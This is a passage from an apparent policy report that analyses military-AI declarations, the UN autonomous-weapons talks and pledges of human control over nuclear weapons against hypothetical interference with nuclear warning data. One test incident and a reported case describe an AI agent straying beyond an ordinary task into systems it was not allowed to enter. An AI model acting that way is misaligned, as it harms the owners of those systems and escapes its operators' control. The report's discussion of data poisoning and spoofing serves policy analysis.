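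The Blueprint mentions cyber security briefly. It lists AI in cyber operations among the uses that deserve attention, malicious use among the risks, and better cyber security among many topics for further discussion. Paragraph 6 goes a little further and supports controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI. It does not define those actors, and it covers access to military AI, whereas a criminal gang could break into a network with a commercial model, as the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 show.

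China did not endorse the Blueprint, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. Yet about two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may therefore have objected more to the Blueprint's broader wording, or to the forum, than to human control itself.

### What the A Coruña text covers

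The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, after the hosts postponed it from September 2025. Its outcome document, REAIM's Pathways to Action, has 28 paragraphs. It is much more specific than the earlier texts about how an AI system might be attacked, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

Paragraph 11 is about assurance, meaning the testing and other evidence that give people grounds to trust a system. The endorsers call it critical to consider "cyber threats and adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs". An intruder could corrupt decision support at any of these three points, by altering the radar readings that go into a program, the program itself, or the assessment that appears on an officer's screen. The paragraph also raises the possibility that AI will advance faster than the methods for testing it.

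Under paragraph 17, states should strengthen measures that protect the integrity, availability and confidentiality of data, and should reduce the risk of "poisoning or other manipulation, also by non-state actors, including terrorist groups". Data poisoning means planting corrupted data, usually in a model's training data, so that the model later makes mistakes that suit the attacker. The test incidents threaten the integrity and availability of data.

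Of the four texts, this paragraph comes closest to covering interference by a third party. It applies to data in general, so it would cover a missile warning system, though the text never mentions one. But it appears under a heading for action "at the national level" and says only that a state should protect its own data from terrorists, without requiring anything of the state where the terrorists live.

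The endorsers also support audit trails and ways to report incidents in paragraph 18, and digital forensics in paragraph 20. After an intrusion, good records could help investigators show that a rival was not responsible. But both paragraphs also come under the national heading, and their stated purpose is to make a state's own forces accountable. They do not commit a victim to sharing its findings with the country it suspects.

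Paragraph 23 covers international confidence-building measures, and item (d) is "Considering crisis-communication arrangements to reduce risks of potential unintended escalation". This is a very weak commitment, since the document invites states to take voluntary measures where appropriate, and this measure is only to consider an arrangement. Paragraph 24 mentions directories of contact points, but as a way to help countries with fewer resources. The text does not set up a hotline or name any contacts.

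The following table compares the texts on the three points most relevant to outside interference.

| Text | Nuclear weapons | Cyber threats | Hostile non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Human control over informing and executing decisions | Security testing only | Not mentioned |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Not mentioned | Security testing only | Not mentioned |
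| Call to Action, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; a general point on data protection | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Human control, in the wording of February 2023 | Brief references in lists | Terrorists who might acquire weapons of mass destruction; "irresponsible actors" |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Not mentioned | Cyber threats and manipulation of data, models and outputs | Terrorists who might manipulate data |

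Sources disagree on why the declarations keep leaving out nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says the omission at A Coruña was unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. In Depp's account of the Political Declaration, the states reluctant to include nuclear weapons were worried about legitimising them.

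Both explanations may be right about different texts, but the first is incomplete. The United States proposed the original clause and endorsed the Blueprint, which contained the same wording. RSIS is also discussing a more demanding proposal, a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, which an expert commission set up through REAIM recommended in 2025. Reluctance to negotiate a treaty does not explain why the summit also left out a non-binding sentence that more than 60 countries had accepted in Seoul.

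### Who signed at A Coruña, and who did not

Of the 85 states that attended, 35 had endorsed the Pathways to Action when the summit closed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45, well below the total for Seoul. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on that list.

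The United States was a leading supporter of the first two summits but took little part in this one, which Just Security connects to the Trump administration's wider rejection of international rule-making. In October 2025 the United States had voted against what became General Assembly resolution 80/58, on military AI, warning that it could lead to centralised global control over the technology. The administration's reasons for rejecting the UN text apply fairly well to the summit, although the Pathways to Action contains no control mechanism.

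China's reasons are harder to establish. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the foreign ministry's account of the summit, which supports human control of weapons and a larger role for the UN but does not explain the refusal to sign. Jin Liang, a writer for the Beijing Daily, offers an explanation in an unofficial commentary. He thinks China considers "responsible use" too vague, worries that the rules could preserve the advantage of countries that developed military AI first, and wants to remain free to develop its own systems while it catches up. Nuclear language may have been the main obstacle in Seoul, but China still did not sign after it was removed.

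Jin also points out that neither power can easily verify what software the other's military is using, so each fears restraining itself while the other cheats. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the same problem to Reuters as a "prisoner's dilemma". Delegates also told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments find it hard to commit when they do not know how their relations with Washington will develop.

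### The three test incidents

In incident A, an outside state interferes with a nuclear-armed country's warning data and poses as that country's rival. The Political Declaration would apply to the attacker only if it had endorsed the declaration and used military AI for the intrusion. Even then, the declaration would mainly call on it to obey existing international law and oversee its software properly. The REAIM texts are no stricter. They call for military AI that does not undermine international security, but contain no specific promise to stay out of another country's command networks or avoid impersonating someone else.

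A crisis-communication arrangement under paragraph 23(d) would help the innocent rival more, if one existed. Both governments would have to take part, but no two nuclear rivals have both endorsed the Pathways to Action, so the states most likely to blame each other wrongly have not both agreed in this forum even to consider such an arrangement. Spain's list of endorsing states includes Pakistan but not India, and France and the United Kingdom but not Russia.

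In incident B, the attackers are criminals or terrorists. Paragraph 17 of the Pathways to Action describes this danger and would give the victim a reason to protect its data beforehand. Training under the Political Declaration might make the officers more sceptical of what they see. But none of the texts obliges the attackers' home country to stop them, investigate them or hand them over. The Blueprint also does not clearly cover ransomware gangs, because it mentions terrorists only in connection with acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

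In incident C, a company's AI agent enters the data chain while doing an ordinary task. The Political Declaration is addressed to states and concerns their military AI, so it does not cover a civilian agent. If the company were a defence contractor running the agent for an endorsing state's military, measure J would call for a way to shut it down. That would be useful, but the company would still have no duty to tell the country whose screens had gone wrong.

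The REAIM texts address industry as well as governments, which makes them slightly more relevant to cyberattacks by third parties. The Pathways to Action also invites companies, "as applicable", to keep audit trails and report incidents. But its subject is still AI in the military domain, so a firm that sells an agent for medical research would not expect the invitation to apply to it. OpenAI took 83 days to email the Australian agency whose website its agent had breached. None of these documents would have set a deadline for that email or specified a better address to send it to.

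### Are the declarations empty?

From the start, critics have called these texts empty. Gizmodo headlined its 2023 article *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the American declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The official objected that a voluntary declaration would weaken the effort to negotiate a binding treaty.

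Supporters reply that the declarations influence what defence ministries do. An American official said in March 2024 that the Political Declaration was "not just a piece of paper", according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Steene and Jenks point out that measure A commits states to applying the principles in their armed forces. In principle, this could affect which systems a ministry buys, what tests it requires from suppliers and how it trains operators.

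The United States is a poor test of this claim because it was asking other governments to do what it had already decided to do. Steene and Jenks trace several measures to earlier Pentagon policies, and Depp describes the February text as essentially a restatement of American policy. The evidence has to come from countries that changed their practices afterwards.

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran for the summit hosts in 2025. Governments in every region reported progress since 2024, including new national strategies and good practices in procurement, legal review and training. Afina partly credits the regular regional meetings for this progress. But the governments were describing their own progress, UNIDIR had organised the meetings, and some of these countries would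 probably have written military AI policies anyway. The report is decent evidence that officials are working on the subject, but weaker evidence that the declarations caused them to.

The consultations also included an exercise on buying and using military AI, in which participants chose the assurances they would want from a supplier and discussed how to respond to an incident. Participants worried about non-state armed groups acquiring AI, the combination of AI with cyber operations, and escalation between nuclear-armed states. Officials were therefore familiar with the concerns behind the test incidents by 2025, but the summit text that followed covered only some of them.

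Governments became less willing to sign the declarations as the texts grew more specific, which also suggests that the texts have some content. Afina told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies at A Coruña, although that document was as non-binding as the previous ones. States would have little reason to withhold a signature if it had no consequences. The quarrel between the United States and its allies also reduced the number of signatures, so the content cannot explain the whole drop from more than 60 endorsers to 45.

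Companies may be the more important audience. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that companies' design choices shape a military system long before anyone deploys it. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms that supply military AI. UNIDIR expected the guidelines to give governments a clearer idea of what responsible procurement involves, and was still looking for companies to help develop them (UNIDIR, 2026).

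The criticism that the declarations are empty is therefore too strong for procurement and training, but about right for relations between states. Paragraphs 11 and 17 of the Pathways to Action give purchasing officers a good reason to write tests against falsified sensor data into their contracts. Such tests make a warning system safer from every kind of intruder without anyone having to identify the attacker, but they would not help a rival government prove its innocence within twenty minutes.

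## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva could end in a binding treaty, unlike the REAIM summits. In November 2026, governments extended the talks for two years without deciding whether they wanted a treaty. Even a treaty would do little against interference with a nuclear warning system, because it would regulate weapons, and an intruder can corrupt a data link without using a weapon or tampering with one. A second UN discussion, on military AI in general, is broad enough to include warning systems, but the General Assembly set it up only as an exchange of views.

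### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its 128 parties include every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, but it does not cover nuclear weapons. The parties regulate one type of weapon at a time by adding protocols, which states join separately. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

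The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. This gives the major military powers a reason to stay in the talks, since nobody can outvote them, but it also lets any of them prevent a treaty.

A Group of Governmental Experts has led the work on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Its members spent much of 2025 arguing about which weapons the talks should cover. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because weapons that only injure people or destroy objects raise similar problems. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target by themselves, because they feared that a looser definition would include guided missiles. Radar feeds were well outside what any of these states had in mind.

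On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report containing the "elements" of a possible future instrument. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a weapon combined with technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The description excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the test was what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

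### What became of the hacking principle

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the parties to the convention endorsed. Under the sixth, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" (feeding a system false data that looks genuine). They should also consider the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons.

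Governments had therefore agreed four years before the first REAIM summit that an outsider might interfere with an autonomous weapon. But the principle is not binding, and it concerns only what a state does about its own new weapons, so it places no duty on the country where the hackers live.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft dated 18 December, omits even this modest idea and contains no reference to hacking, spoofing, cyber security or terrorists. Some of its provisions would still help against an intruder. Under the draft, states should test their weapons in realistic simulations, train the operators and make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. This last measure concerns changes the system makes itself, for example through machine learning,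 so someone who had broken in could still change the mission.

The provision most likely to cover third parties is in the section on accountability, which requires states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". This would cover a terrorist group or a company through the government of the country where it operates, but only if the violation related to lethal autonomous weapons.

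The group made further cuts in September. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed this paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, records that Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia also wanted the text to address transfers of autonomous military technology and the risk of diversion (weapons ending up with someone other than the intended buyer). This was close to the 2019 concern about terrorists. Armenia left the issue for future work, and the group adopted its report the next day.

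Summaries of the adopted report suggest that it did not restore the hacking principle. 日本時事新聞 lists measures on human command, limits on targets and duration, deactivation, biased data and automation bias. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch covered similar subjects when he presented the report to a preparatory meeting. Neither account mentions hackers or terrorists, although a summary could easily omit a short phrase.

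The omission probably reflects the group's focus on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Most of the debate was about what this law requires of people who use autonomous weapons, and cyber security may have looked like a technical matter for each defence ministry. Those who wanted a stronger text also mostly had other concerns. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons and that criminals or terrorists might use them, but it gave this as a reason to ban weapons that target people. Its other main proposal was to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as military radars. The paper does not discuss protecting those radars from intruders.

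States have not withdrawn the 2019 principle. India told the preparatory meeting that the new elements build on the guiding principles, and suggested that governments use the group to compare how they apply both. If the other parties agree, they could use these comparisons to ask what each country does to protect its weapons from hackers.

### Two more years of talks

Pressure for treaty negotiations had been growing before the parties met in November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the September report as an incomplete record of the progress made but a good enough starting point.

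On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a draft resolution calling on the parties to the CCW to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. In December 2025 the full Assembly had made a weaker request, asking the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and 164 states had voted for it. The five opponents could not block the new resolution in the Assembly, but all of them except North Korea are parties to the CCW, where each has a veto.

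The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of discussing them again first. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most participating governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

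The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that no one had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces used them properly.

Russia was more sceptical of any new rules. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that existing law fully covered these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. At the conference, Russia also raised procedural objections, according to JURIST. The parties did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document does not name who objected, but advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, according to the Associated Press'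 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The other nuclear-armed parties were divided. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and in 2025 France and Pakistan had joined 40 other states in saying they were ready for negotiations. India preferred further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

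The table, based on documents summarised by 日本時事新聞, compares the main proposals with the outcome.

| Proposal or decision | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
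| Decision adopted | Instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the decision, the experts will draft an instrument that sets out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Their 2028 report is to include a recommendation on whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027 and the second from 30 August to 3 September.

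This goes somewhat further than the previous mandate, because the group will now write the instrument itself rather than only assemble elements of one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable. The experts still have to agree on the text and the recommendation by consensus, so the United States and Russia can each block a binding protocol in 2028, just as they could in 2026. Turkey might also object, since it said for the record in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

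Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then go ahead, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. 日本時事新聞 raises this objection from Japan's point of view, since Japan could accept limits that did not apply to China, Russia or North Korea. The same problem would arise with nuclear warning, because the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals would probably stay out.

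### Military AI at the General Assembly

The Assembly also discusses artificial intelligence in the military domain, a wider subject that can include early-warning and decision-support systems as well as weapons. It adopted Resolution 80/58 on this subject in December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 167 votes in favour, five against and five abstentions. Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

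The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links its change of position to President Trump's aim to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and to technology companies' claims that even mild international controls would hold them back. Officially, the United States objected to the risk of centralised global control. This objection concerned where the process might lead, since the resolution created no controls and only encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and arranged a meeting.

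Russia's vote against resolution 80/58 fits its position in Geneva, where its delegate told the September 2026 meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. The delegate was not talking about the resolution, so the remark is only indirect evidence of why Russia opposed it.

Report A/80/78, published in 2025, was the first by a UN secretary-general on AI in the military domain. In resolution 80/58, the General Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, where states could respond to the report's observations and conclusions. The agenda included opportunities and challenges, proposals for new norms, and next steps. Klare describes a planned three-day meeting, after which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would prepare a summary for the Assembly's autumn session.

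Delegates could raise cyberattacks and non-state actors under "challenges", but the format did not allow them to adopt commitments on either. A summary can show that many governments share a concern, and the Assembly can use it in a later resolution. The summary does not oblige a government to stop a criminal group or warn another country about an intrusion.

The Assembly may still be a better place than the CCW to raise the subject. In May 2025, 96 states attended its two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Bruun and colleagues report that many participants welcomed the chance to discuss matters that get less attention in Geneva, including the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict and their spread to non-state actors. Most still preferred to keep the main talks in the CCW. The Assembly has a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, 80/23, which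 is closer to the test incidents than anything in the Geneva talks.

### Why a weapons treaty fits the test incidents badly

An agreement under the CCW would apply to the test incidents only if they involved an autonomous weapon, and most of its rules would also require an armed conflict. The data chain in all three incidents does not select or engage targets, so it does not meet the description of an autonomous weapon. Software that advises officers does not meet it either, as long as people decide whether to fire.

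One possible exception is a warning radar that also guides missile defences. If it fed data to an interceptor that could choose and attack targets by itself, a government could argue that the radar was part of an autonomous weapon. The 2019 principle would then give the owner of a new system of this kind a reason to protect it against spoofing. The principle would not cover a radar used only for nuclear warning.

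The intruder's tools are also hard to classify as an autonomous weapon, because the September elements describe a combination that includes a weapon and can cause death. An AI agent may select a computer and break into it without human help, which sounds a little like selecting and engaging a target. Software that puts false readings on a screen could contribute to deaths if officers believed them, but calling it a lethal weapon for that reason would be a considerable stretch.

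Another difficulty is that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflicts, either between states or involving organised armed groups, and the test incidents happen in peacetime. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage could ever start an armed conflict. A victim of incident A would have good reason not to argue that it had, because invoking the laws of war would in effect mean declaring itself at war with the wrongly suspected rival.

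In incident B, a ransomware gang is not a party to an armed conflict merely because it has attacked a military network. The draft duty to suppress violations by people on a state's territory applies only to violations related to autonomous weapons. If it also covered interference with military networks, the victim could complain to the government of the state where the gang operates, and that government would have to act.

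Incident C involves a problem that does concern the Red Cross, which is that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. After the November conference, the Red Cross pointed to signs of this, according to 日本時事新聞, and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. An agent that moves from an office task into a warning network is unpredictable in much the same way, but it is a civilian product, which the CCW does not regulate. The December draft would require states to have ways to investigate and report incidents, but only internally, and only where an autonomous weapon may have been involved in a violation of humanitarian law, so the company in incident C would have no duty under it to tell anyone what its agent had done.

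## The pledges to keep nuclear weapons under human control

The most widely shared promise about AI and nuclear weapons is that people will stay in control of the weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have each made some version of it since 2022, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded a broader version. None of these texts is legally binding. A state that kept the promise would not let a machine start a nuclear war by itself, but it could still launch missiles because an outsider had given its leaders false data.

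### How the wording changed

In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The conference ended without an agreed document, so the promise remained theirs alone. The United States then reused the wording in the first version of its Political Declaration, and the Seoul Blueprint later included it.

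As in those later texts, the word "informing" extends the promise to warning data and analysis. But the promise covers only "critical" actions, which the three governments did not list. "Involvement" is also loose enough that a government could claim a person is involved if he watches a screen while software sorts the data.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment does not cover sensors, analysis software or communication links. Either country could automate its whole early-warning system without breaking it, as long as a person made the final decision. The narrower scope may explain why China accepted this commitment after declining to endorse the Blueprint.

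The broadest version of the pledge is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which applies to all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

| Version | What people must control | Warning data and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Covered where "critical" |
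| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| General Assembly, 2025 | All NC3 systems, with or without AI | Covered |

### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico introduced the resolution, which Klare calls the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3. Its nine preamble paragraphs give the reasons for acting, and its four operative paragraphs contain the requests.

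The first three paragraphs of the preamble say that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and that measures to reduce the risk in the meantime are urgent but no substitute for elimination. The fourth notes that states are building AI into weapons and the systems that support them.

In the fifth paragraph, the Assembly expresses concern that AI-driven decision-making could weaken human control and leave less time to respond. It also mentions "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which could include false missiles appearing on a screen because of a fault or an intruder. The Assembly fears that the result could be "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons".

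The sixth paragraph comes closest to addressing cyberattacks. It lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the "inherent technical limitations" of AI systems and warns that misleading outputs could have catastrophic results. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter from a disarmament campaign group, singled out this passage as an important part of the draft. But the paragraph treats intrusion as a weakness of the software, alongside bias, and not as an attack by one country or group on another. It also concerns only AI systems, so it would not cover the hacking of a satellite link that doesn't use AI.

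The next two paragraphs take note of the existing pledges. They quote the American and Chinese statement of 2024 and most of the 2022 wording, which they present as the policy of France and the United Kingdom, without mentioning the United States. The Assembly also urges other governments to make explicit declarations like the American and Chinese one. The last paragraph of the preamble is about the possible benefits of AI, but only for disarmament, such as verifying that a country has given up its weapons.

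In operative paragraph 1, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. The word "including" means that the paragraph also covers older equipment, such as the cables and radar links that fall outside the Political Declaration. Although "demands" is strong language, the Assembly can only make recommendations. The paragraph does not specify who must maintain control, but the obvious answer is the state that owns the system.

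Under paragraph 2, nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so should publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also explain how they put this into practice, though only voluntarily and without harming their national security. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon state" means only the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore argue that the request does not apply to them.

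Paragraph 3 calls for disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures. A hotline or a duty to report intrusions would fit most naturally among these measures. But their stated purpose is to maintain human control, so supporters of a hotline would have to argue that an intruder threatens that control. That argument seems reasonable, but no government is obliged to accept it. Paragraph 4 put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026.

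The Assembly therefore named intrusion as a danger but asked for no specific action against it. The four operative paragraphs do not require states to secure their command systems against outsiders, stay out of each other's systems or warn anyone of an accident. Klare presents the resolution as a way to reduce the risk that false or corrupted data will "poison" nuclear decision-making. The resolution does not itself reduce that risk, though the talks it calls for might eventually do so.

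### The vote and the reasons for it

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United Nations lists the other opponents as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

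The United States, the United Kingdom and France opposed the resolution, although they had already promised much of what it demanded. According to a second commentary from RSIS, published in January 2026, they objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. The objection is accurate, since the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, and it is also serious. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in India, explains that better information processing could reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch.

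But a missing sentence about benefits seems a weak reason to vote against human control, especially when countries could abstain. RSIS thinks the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. ORF similarly believes they wanted to avoid future commitments that could limit their strategy. The scope of paragraph 1 may also have mattered, because the three allies had promised human control over certain critical actions, while the Assembly was asking for it over every sensor, computer and communication link in the system.

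Russia argued that it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. That objection was to the forum, and leaves open whether Russia would accept the principle. The preamble records pledges by the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia. In Geneva, Russia has argued that each state should choose its own form of human control over autonomous weapons. According to ORF, Russian writing on military AI includes proposals to use AI in planning nuclear retaliation, so a clear Russian pledge would be especially valuable.

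China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS, but abstained. A vote against human control would have been awkward to explain after China's own promise a year earlier, but the United States was in the same position and voted against.

Pakistan complained that the resolution did not cover the risks that AI poses to nuclear stability outside NC3, and that it ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. The first complaint is relevant to third-party cyberattacks because a break-in to an ordinary military network can cause alarm without reaching NC3.

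India abstained on the resolution, although its general position is close to the text's. In October 2025 it told the First Committee that human judgement and oversight were essential in military uses of AI. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, partly because its political leaders keep tight control over the weapons. But ORF also advises the government to stay flexible as its rivals adopt AI, which may be a reason to avoid a promise covering the whole system. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* does not list Israel or North Korea among the countries that explained their votes.

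The Assembly also voted separately on two paragraphs. The one that mentions intrusion passed by 104 votes to seven, with 47 abstentions. The decision to return to the subject in 2026 passed by 104 to eight, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's totals do not show what critics disliked about the first paragraph. They may have objected to the claim that such weaknesses are inherent in AI rather than to the word "intrusion".

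### What governments did in 2026

The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the first large meeting that could have taken up the Assembly's request. The treaty's parties include all five of the states that Russia wanted to discuss the matter first, and almost every country without nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The conference ended in May without consensus on a final document, so any wording on AI in the drafts is not an agreed commitment.

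The subject returned to the General Assembly that autumn, but it is unclear whether the Assembly adopted a successor to resolution 80/23. Mexico, the resolution's main sponsor, was still promoting its initiative. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, told reporters in Madrid on 3 November that AI should never decide to use weapons of mass destruction and that people must always be involved. His summary covers more weapons than the resolution, since it would include chemical and biological ones, but less of the process that leads to their use. In that respect it is closer to the American and Chinese promise, which leaves out sensors and warning data.

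Another appeal followed on 4 December, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty took effect in 2021, and its members reject nuclear weapons altogether. The 75 parties called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, so the appeal could only show that the idea has wide support among countries without nuclear weapons, which was already clear from the vote a year earlier.

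The pledge has thus spread most widely among governments without nuclear weapons. The United States and China remain the only nuclear rivals to have made the pledge to each other, and their summit in September 2026 led to a separate channel for AI incidents.

### A president who sees the wrong data

Suppose an outsider alters the software that merges a country's satellite and radar readings, so that it shows a dozen missiles rising from a rival's submarines when there are none. The officers on duty discuss the reading, brief the president and present the options. The president asks questions, thinks for four minutes and orders a strike. People have made every decision and properly authorised the order, but they have acted on false data.

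Biden and Xi's promise would be unbroken, because a human decided to use the weapons. The 2022 wording is harder to apply. A strict reader could argue that the intruder had taken control of an action critical to informing the decision, so the president's own officials no longer controlled it. The same argument applies to the General Assembly's demand for control over all NC3 systems.

Under this reading, the victim of the attack would, oddly, be the country that failed to keep its promise, because each government promised to control its own nuclear weapons. The intruder would have broken no promise unless one reads paragraph 1 of the resolution as a demand on everyone. That would be a generous reading, and the paragraph is not binding anyway.

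One argument for the pledge is that human judgement is a safeguard against bad data. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly begin with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the error. A machine programmed to retaliate once the readings passed a threshold might have launched a nuclear strike.

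People are also slower than software, which can be an advantage. In Karim (2026), *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warns that the speed of AI could leave less time for deliberation and fewer chances to calm a crisis. If a person has to decide, a rival has a few minutes to call and deny attacking.

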